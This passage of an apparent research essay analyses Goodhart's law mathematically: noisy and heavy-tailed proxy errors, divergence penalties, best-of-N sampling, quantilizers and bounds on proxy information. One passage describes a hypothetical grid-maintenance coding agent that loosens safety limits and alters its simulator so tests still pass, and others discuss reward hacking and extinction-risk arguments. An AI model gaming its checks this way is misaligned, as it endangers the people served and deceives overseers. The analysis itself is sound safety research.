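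The objection is weaker when the principal knows every feature and is only slightly wrong about the weights. The remedy requires knowing the order of the sensitivities. Small errors can reverse that order only for features that are nearly tied, and exchanging those in the wrong direction loses little. The objection still holds for features that nobody can measure or that nobody has thought of.

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less information. The principal builds the best proxy available, lets the agent maximize it, stops the agent when things start to get worse, and then looks for a better proxy. In the two-feature example, an agent that starts with both features at 2 can first use unused resources to raise happiness to 4, which raises the true value from 4 to 6. It begins to sacrifice beauty only after that, and the true value then falls towards 4.25. A principal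 who stops the agent when the true value starts to fall keeps it at about 6, without needing to know the exact value of either feature.

This method doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the true value may fall from the first step. It also requires the principal to notice the decline and be able to switch the agent off. Neth warns that harm may appear only after a delay, and that even a principal who notices it may not know whether the agent, an adversary or an unrelated disaster caused it.

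## Selecting harder on a score that contains random error

So far the planner's proxy has been wrong in the same way about every plan. A score can also contain haphazard error, too high for some plans and too low for others. Suppose that the planner compares a pile of proposed projects and gives each one the score

U = V + X

where V is the project's true value and X is a random error that is independent of V. The planner funds the project with the highest score. More power here means a more thorough search, with more projects in the pile.

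A project may score highest because it is good or because a large error raised its score, and usually both play a part. The winner's true value therefore tends to be lower than its score. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of their four mechanisms and impossible to avoid with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone.

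### The normal case

Let V and X follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The probability of a true value v together with an error x is then proportional to

exp(−v²/(2·Var(V)) − x²/(2·Var(X)))

Many combinations add up to the same score u. At the likeliest one, moving a little of the score from v to x makes no difference to this probability, which requires v/Var(V) = x/Var(X). Since v + x = u, that gives

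v = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

This is also the average true value of projects with a score of u, because their true values again follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula and show that it nearly holds for small bounded errors too.

In the table below, the error has half the standard deviation of the true value, so the expected true value is 0.8 times the score. Scores and true values are both measured in standard deviations of true value, with an average project at zero.

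| Projects compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value in the pile | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 3.24 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 4.86 | 0.51 |

As selection gets harder, disappointment, the gap between the winner's score and its true value, triples from 0.34 to 1.09, but each increase in selection also yields a better project. Regret grows slowly, and relative regret stays at 10.6 percent, because the ratio of the winner's true value to the best available true value equals the correlation between score and true value, which is 0.894 here.

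If this random error were the only effect, true reward would always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that it doesn't in their experiments with language models, so either the errors there have a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect is also present.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, using Bayes' rule. The planner can lower each score to the true value expected given that score, which removes the disappointment. But this changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others, since shrinking every score by the same fraction doesn't change the ranking. No correction can add information missing from the score, and working out how noisy each score is may take more computation than anyone has available.

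### Wrong weights on normal features

Wrong weights have much the same effect as noise. Let each project's features be independent and normal with the same spread, and let the true value and the proxy be weighted sums of them. The expected true value of a project with score u is then

u · (w₁ŵ₁ + … + wₙŵₙ) / (ŵ₁² + … + ŵₙ²)

The correlation between the proxy and the true value is cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The candidate with the highest proxy score therefore has cos θ times the best true value available, however many candidates there are. The same rule held for a reachable set shaped like a ball, so using weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equal weights again loses 1.9 percent. Selecting harder lowers the true value only if θ exceeds 90 degrees.

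Wrong weights don't always lead to disappointment. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the planner uses equal weights, the fraction in the formula is 1. On average, the winner is then as good as its score, though it is often not the best project available.

These figures assume that health and income are uncorrelated across the pile, even among the most extreme projects, where limits on what is possible may force a trade-off. If the correlation is −0.93, as on McClelland's quarter circle, the loss from using weights of 0.6 and 0.4 rises from 2 percent to 31 percent. Projects then differ little in total value, so the planner's extra weight on health accounts for much more of the difference between their scores. If the true weights are 0.55 and 0.45 and the planner swaps them, selection becomes harmful once the correlation is below about −0.98.

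### When the error has a heavy tail

Suppose that half the projects are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. To reach a score of s, a bad project needs an error of s, while a good one needs only s − 1. A high score is therefore informative to the extent that the larger error is rarer. The table gives the percentage of projects with each score that are good, for three kinds of error:

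| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

The tail of a Laplace distribution decays exactly exponentially, so here an error of s is always about 2.7 times rarer than an error of s − 1. The Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, and its density falls only as the inverse fourth power of the error. An error of 100 is therefore hardly rarer than one of 99, and we can infer almost nothing about the true value from a score of 100.

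Making the errors a tenth the size raises the plateau to 99.995 percent in the Laplace case, but only delays the problem in the Student-t case. There, a project that scores 10 still has a 60 percent chance of being good, though the planner has to look through about a thousand times as many projects to find one with that score.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the same pattern holds whenever the true value has upper and lower limits and the error is independent of it. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's expected true value approaches the maximum with normal error, levels off below it with Laplace error, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed error. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, true value rose and then fell for Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512. The theory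 predicts an eventual fall there too, but much later because the distribution is so close to normal. A test with a few hundred candidates therefore can't establish that selecting from millions is safe.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* compares the tails of the true value V and the error X when V has no upper limit. If X is heavy-tailed (and suitably regular) and its tail is heavier than V's by more than a linear factor, the expected true value falls back to that of an average project as the score threshold rises. This happens because, for moderate values of V, the tail of X is so flat that a good project is hardly more likely than a bad one to reach the threshold. If X's tail instead thins out faster than any exponential, the expected true value rises without limit.

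"Catastrophic" in this literature means that selection achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. Relative regret approaches 100 percent, but the selected projects are no worse on average than projects in general. They can't be worse when the error is independent of true value. For any given error x, a project passes the threshold t if its true value is at least t − x, and requiring a minimum true value never lowers the average. Since this is true for every x, it is also true overall.

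### Weak and strong Goodhart

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between the proxy and the true value among only the top scorers. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation approaches zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong Goodhart when it turns negative, so that further selection lowers the true value.

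If the errors are normally distributed and a tenth the size of the variation in true value, the correlation between score and true value among projects that pass the threshold stays useful until the planner is choosing roughly the top one in 5 × 10²¹. If the errors follow a power law and true value has a ceiling, the correlation becomes negative. A power-law error that exceeds a large amount x tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to x. Worse projects need larger errors to pass the threshold, so they tend to overshoot it by more and score higher than better projects that also pass.

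El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with an overall correlation of 0.9 between the score and the true value, choosing anything narrower than the top 49 percent may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the same applies to anything narrower than the top 14 percent. Choosing the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the true value also has a power-law tail, selection becomes counterproductive only when it is much stricter, in one example at about the top one in four million. If the true value's tail is heavier than the error's, stricter selection never becomes counterproductive.

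### Penalties for departing from a base model

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usual penalty on a language model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its base model doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed error in the proxy reward. However small the developer makes the limit on divergence, some model within that limit has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward.

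For example, suppose the base model's scores follow the Student-t distribution from the table. A new model produces scores above 1,000 one time in 100 and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average score is about 15 higher than the base model's, and its divergence from the base model is only 0.15. Another model produces scores above 100,000 one time in 10,000. Its average is also about 15 higher, but its divergence is 0.002. If the base model's scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.

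The second model behaves like the base model 99.99 percent of the time, so it is hardly more useful unless true value is itself heavy-tailed. The penalty works as developers hope when the error is light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value then rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value is also light-tailed and has no ceiling.

These worthless high scorers exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues note that this depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward would rule out the problem. But bounding the reward has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

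A different penalty may do better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of any response more severely. The order-2 version gives 11.4 and 16.0 for the two models above, so the more extreme model now gets the larger penalty instead of the smaller one. They prove that such a penalty limits how far the proxy reward can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This alone doesn't guarantee any gain in true value, but in their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy reward and a stronger reward model's scores rose together more consistently under Rényi penalties than under the usual one.

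Common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues had to make the tails heavy themselves. Kwa and colleagues had also found light tails in two models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Starling's scores were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the small model's scores were also close to normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous.

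Random samples rarely include extreme values, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a chat model producing it 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 13, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

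### Errors that depend on the true value

Light-tailed error that is independent of true value should never make true reward fall, so light tails make the falls that Gao and colleagues observed harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments probably weren't independent of true value, though they allow that the reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models.

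Dependence does little damage if value and error are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the expected true value is still a fixed fraction of a high score, namely

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

where c is the covariance between V and X. The formula for wrong weights is a special case. The fraction is positive whenever V varies more than X, so harder selection keeps raising true value without limit. This is benign Goodhart, although the correlation among top scorers still falls to zero.

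Other forms of dependence between error and true value can limit the gains from hard selection even when every error is light-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for projects with a true value between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. If the error affected every project, expected true value would be a fifth of the score and would grow with it without limit. When the error affects only the middling projects, nearly all very high scores belong to them, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9. Removing the error from the best and worst projects therefore makes hard selection less useful.

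Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value in this example approaches 0, but it should approach 1, because better projects within the noisy group still need smaller errors to reach the same score. A small change to the example would remove all the gain. If the noisy projects are those with true values between −1 and 0, the limit is 0. If they are those between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, which is worse than picking at random.

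Gui and colleagues prove a general version for true values with an upper and a lower limit. If the error is normally distributed but its spread depends on the true value, very hard selection converges on the true value with the noisiest scores. In their simulations, a proxy with 83 percent rank accuracy still failed this way.

Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar result for right and wrong answers with normally distributed scores. Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and both are equally common. Wrong answers then outnumber right ones at any score above about 2.9, and by more than 60 to 1 at a score of 5.

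The loss can be unlimited when the error has heavy tails and depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is slightly heavier at lower true values. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected outcomes falls towards minus infinity.

Error with a lighter tail can sometimes do more harm. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur where the true value is small, so harder selection drives the true value down toward its minimum of zero. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected true value by 4 for one tail and by 16 for a lighter one. How the error relates to the true value can therefore matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is.

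In practice, a reward model's errors are not always independent of correctness. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average. For three of these reward models, correctness fell as soon as there were two answers to choose from, and it was 8 to 17 percentage points lower with all 32. Independent error can't make selection worse than random, so these errors must have been related to correctness. One of the three was a Starling model of the same size as the one whose scores had looked normal.

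### The tail of a weight error

A wrong weight creates an error of its own. If the proxy has the right features, then

X = (ŵ₁ − w₁)f₁ + … + (ŵₙ − wₙ)fₙ

where fᵢ is the amount of good that a project does on feature i. Making a weight error smaller shrinks X but doesn't change the shape of its tail, so a heavy-tailed feature with a slightly wrong weight gives a small but heavy-tailed error. X is also rarely independent of the true value, because both are built from the same features. The council's original mistake is an exception if health and income are independent and normal with equal spread. The true value is then half their sum and the error a tenth of their difference, and these are independent. With any other distribution, they aren't.

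This dependence often helps. Suppose health and income both have the Student-t tails from earlier. An extreme score then nearly always comes from one extreme feature, which the council values too. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equal ones, relative regret approaches 3.6 percent as the pile grows, which is about twice the loss with normal features but far from a total loss. The theorem on heavy-tailed error doesn't apply because it requires the error to have a heavier tail than the true value, and here the tails are equally heavy.

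The outcome changes if the heavy-tailed feature is one that the council doesn't want. Let health be normal with a true weight of 1, and let street lamps have Student-t tails and a proxy weight of 0.01:

| True weight of lamps | True value under ever harder selection |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | rises without limit, and relative regret shrinks towards zero |
| 0 | falls back to that of an average project |
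| −0.001 | falls without limit |

The error is so small that lamps don't dominate the choice until the planner selects about the top one in 100 million. If lamps followed a normal distribution with the same spread as health, the error in the last row would lose only 0.006 percent of the best value at any level of selection. So the loss also stays small with heavy tails if the proxy only misjudges how much a good thing matters, but not if it rewards something worthless or harmful.

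*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the tail theorems to argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the error, and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. This worry is reasonable when the proxy omits features. It is weaker when the proxy includes every feature with the right sign and roughly the right weight, because an extreme score then requires an extreme amount of something the principal wants.

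## Searching beyond the cases in which the proxy was reliable

Random error that is independent of true value can make hard selection useless, but it can't make the selected projects worse than average. A search can produce worse-than-average results if it reaches outcomes unlike any in which people observed the proxy working. This is called extremal Goodhart, and an example from Garrabrant shows how it can reverse the gains from optimization.

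Let the proxy score U and the true value V both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. So far this resembles the normal case of random error. But suppose also that only outcomes with U² + V² below 100 are possible.

The edge doesn't affect ordinary outcomes. Their expected true value is 0.8 times the score, so searching harder raises both. The line V = 0.8·U meets the edge at a score of about 7.8 and a true value of about 6.2. Beyond that point, higher-scoring outcomes must have lower true values, because V can't exceed √(100 − U²).

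| Score | Average true value, no edge | Average true value, with the edge | Highest possible true value, with the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 7.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 9.9 | 7.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column is the regressional case, in which the score becomes more and more inflated but true value keeps rising. The third column rises with it at first, then falls to the value of an average outcome. (At a score of 7.8, the average is 5.8 and not 6.2 because the edge removes the better half of the outcomes with that score.)

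Tests would give little warning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the best of N draws from this normal distribution averages at most √(2 log N). For a billion draws, that limit is 6.4, and true value is still rising at that score. An average of 7.8 takes at least 16 trillion draws, and a score of 9 takes roughly 3 × 10²⁵. A planner who samples at random will never notice the edge, but one who can calculate which outcome scores highest will go straight to it. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

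Small weight errors can produce the same reversal, but only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape. Suppose that health and income vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the planner uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equal ones. Rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.98. If the edge of the possible outcomes has the same shape as before when plotted by proxy and true value, the top-scoring outcome again has a true value of zero. But its health is 36 standard deviations above average and its income 36 below. Such an extreme exchange would have to be possible in a world where health and income can't both rise by 6. If the edge is instead a circle when plotted by health and income, the planner again loses only 1.9 percent of the best achievable true value.

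### Weights that were right for ordinary amounts

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways in which a proxy can fail at the extremes. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, someone fits a simple formula to ordinary cases, where the terms it leaves out are small, and search then moves to cases where those terms are large. For example, x units of spending on clinics might be worth x − x²/1,000, because clinics end up competing for the same nurses. A town that has never spent more than 20 units could use x as its proxy with an error of at most about 2 percent. But the true value peaks at 500 units, and at 1,000 units the clinics are worth nothing.

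A proxy can also fail through a change in regime, where the formula is right for the observed cases but a different relationship holds elsewhere. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way. More data from calm days wouldn't reveal this.

On both routes, a weight error that is small in ordinary cases may not stay small. At 20 units, the next unit spent on clinics is worth 0.96, so the proxy's weight of 1 is nearly right. By 600 units, the next unit is worth −0.2, and the same weight has the wrong sign. A weight error measured on ordinary cases therefore applies to the agent's later choices only if the functions fᵢ, which convert amounts into value, are also correct for extraordinary amounts.

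### Low average error

Developers usually judge a proxy by its average error on ordinary cases. Regret is at most twice the largest error, but a low average doesn't rule out a large error in a rare case, and search can find such cases.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out the consequences for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. They measure the reward model's quality by ε², its average squared error on the answers the language model ordinarily gives.

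Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. Every score could be right except that one worthless answer, sampled with probability 1 in 10,000, gets the top score of 1. The average squared error is then 1/10,000, or ε². If the highest-scoring of 100 sampled answers is chosen, it is the worthless one 1 percent of the time. With 10,000 samples, the worthless answer is chosen 63 percent of the time, and with 100,000 almost always.

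If the proxy's average squared error is at most ε², an answer with a probability of 1/N can still have an error of ε√N. Best-of-N sampling finds such an answer fairly often, so the worst-case regret grows with √N. Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret with two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the other is ε√N. They also construct cases in which regret grows in proportion to ε√N. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case regret is on the order of ε^(2/3), or about 0.05 when ε is 0.01, ignoring constants.

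Some of this loss is unavoidable. For any method of using the scores, there is provably a case with a regret of at least ¼·ε·√C, where C measures how rare good answers are in ordinary output. With ε at 0.01, this bound is 0.025 if the ideal answer appears once in 100 tries (C = 100) and 0.25 if it appears once in 10,000. One method comes within a constant factor of the bound by restricting how far any answer's probability can rise above its ordinary level. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as the developer draws more candidates.

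Wrong weights can't produce an isolated mistake like the worthless answer with a perfect score. Suppose the proxy has the right features, and in ordinary cases these vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the average squared error in those cases is ε², the vector of weight errors has length ε. The error in any other case is then at most ε times the length of that case's feature vector, so errors grow steadily with distance from the average case instead of spiking.

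The features may not vary independently in ordinary cases. Suppose that health and income have a correlation of 0.99 across the towns used to test the proxy. A planner who overweights health by d and underweights income by d makes an average squared error of 0.02·d². An ε of 0.01 is then compatible with a d of 0.07, or with a d of 0.7 if the correlation is 0.9999. The proxy would do very well in these tests, but once the dominated options are gone, the planner has to trade health against income, and the weight error has its full effect. Low average error is therefore good evidence of accurate weights only if the test cases included towns that were rich and sick, or poor and healthy.

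Cross and colleagues show that a test of average agreement guarantees little when the proxy may take any form. One of their models treats the world as an n-dimensional cube. The developers make sure that the proxy differs from the true value by more than a tolerance α in less than a share β of cases. However small α and β are, some proxy passes this test and still leads to the worst possible outcome under full optimization. Roughly, one can build such a proxy by copying the true value and adding a thin spike at the worst point. The spike need not be very thin if the world has many dimensions. In ten dimensions, a spike a fifth as wide as the cube in each direction fills about a ten-millionth of its volume.

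Like their result on tradeoff proxies, this one shows only what is possible, and they call this proxy "not particularly natural". They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. One could try to estimate the risk by assuming that training favors simple functions, but they point out that each proxy's probability would then depend heavily on the language used to measure simplicity.

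### Quantilizers

If the proxy is reliable only near familiar behavior, a developer can keep the agent there. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a limit for errors that always lie within a range of width M. If the agent's behavior has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of d from the base model's, its average error differs from the base model's by at most M·√(d/2). If M is 1 and d is 0.02, the limit is 0.1. This limits the new error but doesn't guarantee any improvement. It doesn't conflict with the results on heavy tails because it applies only to bounded errors.

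Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different restriction, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The designer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same position, weighted by how likely they are. A maximizer would take the action with the highest proxy score, but a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score.

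A q-quantilizer never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behavior causes one at most once in 100,000. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are disastrous.

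The price is a weaker search. The table applies quantilizers to Garrabrant's example, with ordinary outcomes as the base distribution:

| Agent | Average score | Average true value | Limit on a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 2.67 | 2.13 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001-quantilizer | 4.95 | 3.96 | none |
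| Maximizer | 10 | 0 | none |

All the quantilizers beat the maximizer because none gets near the edge. But narrowing the selection from the top tenth to the top hundredth raises the true value by only half and allows ten times as much risk.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilization's guarantee is the best available. It treats an action's true value as its proxy score plus a remainder that the proxy omits, and assumes that human demonstrations lose at most k on average through this remainder. If the proxy never underrates an action, a q-quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the proxy can underrate actions by up to c, a 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further 9c, because unnoticed benefits in most of the demonstrations could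 offset serious harm in the top tenth when the average is taken.

The result changes if the proxy never overrates an action by more than c. The best guarantee then comes either from maximizing the proxy or from copying the demonstrations. A proxy with slightly wrong weights on features with a limited range falls under this case, because it can't overrate any action by much. Quantilizers are useful when the proxy makes large errors on rare actions.

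Quantilizers are less useful when most of the high-scoring options are bad. One example is the earlier planner, who has a million units to spend and gives worthless lamps a weight of 0.01. If the base distribution is random splits, the average split is worth 667. The top tenth by proxy score are the splits that put at least 90 percent into lamps, so a 0.1-quantilizer gets 211 on average. That is better than the maximizer's 50 but far worse than choosing a split at random.

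MIRI also notes that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and performs poorly in repeated games, partly because the factor of 1/q compounds. Over six separate decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times more likely than it was under the base distribution, even though each action is fairly ordinary.

Carey also tried the method on three simulated control tasks and games with flawed rewards. In one, the agent is supposed to hop forward but is rewarded for leaning forward, so a maximizer leans until it falls over. Quantilizers achieved higher true reward than maximizers in all three. But they did clearly better than plain imitation of human players only in the hopping task, and somewhat worse in the other two.

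### How much a safe proxy must contain

Quantilizers avoid the extremes by limiting the search. One could instead try to make the proxy good enough to remain reliable under a full search, and Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true objective that would take.

A designer's true reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every possible outcome. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward before either knows what the environment will allow. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, and it follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on outcomes. More power here means knowing more about the environment, which improves the agent's search without enlarging the set of outcomes it can reach.

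They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. The baseline, which they call the *contemporary value*, is the best that a policy chosen in ignorance can achieve. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the most that a fully informed agent can achieve in expectation by maximizing a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to suit that goal. The theorem concerns settings where the primordial value is far below the contemporary value, and performance below a threshold V† between the two counts as catastrophic.

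The last ingredient is attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, and average this over the environments that might turn out to be real. Let p be the highest such average for any outcome. If the agent's performance reaches the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · D(V†, b)

bits of information about the true reward. Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward obtained in that case, and D(V†, b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and b.

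In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, but 60 percent of blindly chosen policies end safely. The primordial value is then 0.001 and the contemporary value is 0.6, and we can set the threshold at 0.5. We can leave the standard deviation out of b in this case, so the divergence is about 4 bits.

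Now let the outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, with only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy's favorite outcome has to be safe often enough in all of them. Each group needs about 4 bits, and since the value of one outcome says nothing about another, the designer can't use the same bits twice:

| Attainability of an outcome | Information the proxy needs |
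|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits, or half a megabyte |
| 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion bits, or half a terabyte |

Attainability affects the required divergence far more than the rarity of safe outcomes does. If safe outcomes were a thousand times rarer, one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the required divergence would rise from 4 bits to 9, whereas making each outcome a thousand times less attainable would multiply it by a thousand.

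Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could patch either flaw after discovering it, but couldn't list every such flaw in advance. An outcome here is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, and any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, each of which could take terabytes to specify.

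A weaker search needs much less information. Their other main result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent that maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, where λ measures optimization pressure, minus a penalty for departing from the policies that looked best before any information was available. For any amount of information above zero, even a thousandth of a bit, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a level of pressure at which the agent beats the contemporary value. The result requires only that some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand sometimes turn out better than others.

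This works because a slight push towards policies with a higher proxy reward raises true value whenever the two are positively correlated among the starting policies. As in Garrabrant's example, true value rises and then falls. However, the theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to find the right amount of optimization pressure, so a designer would still need something like a stopping rule.

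### Do slightly wrong weights fit this model?

The requirement grows so fast because the theorem assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues list as a limitation. Under this assumption, learning that one history of the electricity grid ends in a blackout gives the agent no information about a history that differs by one log entry.

Their extended theorem gives all the outcomes in a cluster, or cell, the same value. The formula is unchanged, except that p is now the attainability of a cell, the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in it. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all, so a whole cell may be no more attainable than one outcome in it.

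That is plausible for narrow cells and less so for broad ones. Suppose one cell contained every history in which the grid keeps running and nobody tampers with the safety limits. A competent agent could probably reach one of them in most environments. With an attainability of one half, the calculation above would give a requirement of only 8 bits. So the strength of the theorem's conclusion depends on how finely we have to divide the world before outcomes in the same cell are about equally good.

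A proxy with the right features and slightly wrong weights doesn't fit either version. If the true value is a weighted sum of n known features, then the values of n sufficiently different outcomes determine the values of all the others. Suppose there are 100 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the designer specifies each weight to the nearest thousandth, which takes about 1,000 bits in total. No weight is off by more than 0.0005, so by the feature-by-feature bound, regret is at most 100 × 0.0005, or 0.05. This limit doesn't depend on how often a typical outcome is attainable or how well the agent knows its environment.

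Someone who takes the theorem seriously can reply that this moves the difficulty into the features. The calculation assumes the agent already has functions that correctly measure health or income in every outcome it could bring about, including ones no doctor or economist has imagined. Writing down those functions might take far more than 1,000 bits. This seems to me the strongest reply, but anyone who makes it concedes the point about weights, because the theorem doesn't describe an agent that measures the right things correctly and weighs them slightly wrongly.

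### Which comes first, the error or the power?

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) makes a related complaint about simple models. It examines what a model must include before it can test the usual argument that pursuing almost any goal specification to the extreme would lead to human extinction, but takes no position on whether that claim is true. One condition is that concepts such as "humans" or "happy" can't be basic ingredients of the environment, because the argument starts from the difficulty of defining them. The council's planner fails this condition because health and income are basic ingredients of its environment. It can show what wrong weights do, but it can't show how likely an AI is to have the right features.

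They also point out that the hypothesis, which they call the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, concerns only the limit of extreme optimization. It doesn't predict that any actual agent will get there, and it doesn't say how much optimization is dangerous for a given goal. Much therefore depends on the order in which one states the claim:

- For every error, there is some level of power at which the error is dangerous.
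- There is some level of power at which every error is dangerous.

The example of the planner who buys worthless lamps shows that the first claim can be true while the second is false. Any positive weight on lamps becomes ruinous at some budget, but no single budget makes every positive weight dangerous. At a budget of a million, for example, any weight up to 0.0005 does no harm.

In Garrabrant's example, the answer depends on whether perfect search counts as a level of power. Perfect search finds the highest possible score, where the true value is zero for any correlation below 1, so it is dangerous however small the error. With random sampling, reaching a score of 9.99 takes about 10⁶⁰ draws at a correlation of 0.8 and more than 10⁵⁰⁰ at 0.98. For any finite number of draws, a sufficiently accurate proxy is safe. For the council's original planner, even perfect search is not dangerous,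 because the loss stays at 2 percent at any budget.

The two claims call for different responses. If a single level of power makes every error dangerous, a designer whose agent will reach that level needs a perfect proxy or a way to restrain the agent. If each error becomes dangerous at its own level of power, the designer can stay safe by improving the proxy as the agent's power grows.

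## What experiments with trained agents show

The council's planner always finds the outcome that its proxy ranks highest. Trained agents often don't, and it is hard to predict which outcome they will reach instead. Researchers have therefore trained agents of differing power on the same flawed proxy and measured the true value they achieve. Most of these experiments used proxies with a missing feature or an exploitable flaw. The few that used wrong weights are the only direct tests of whether power magnifies weight errors.

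### Nine flawed rewards

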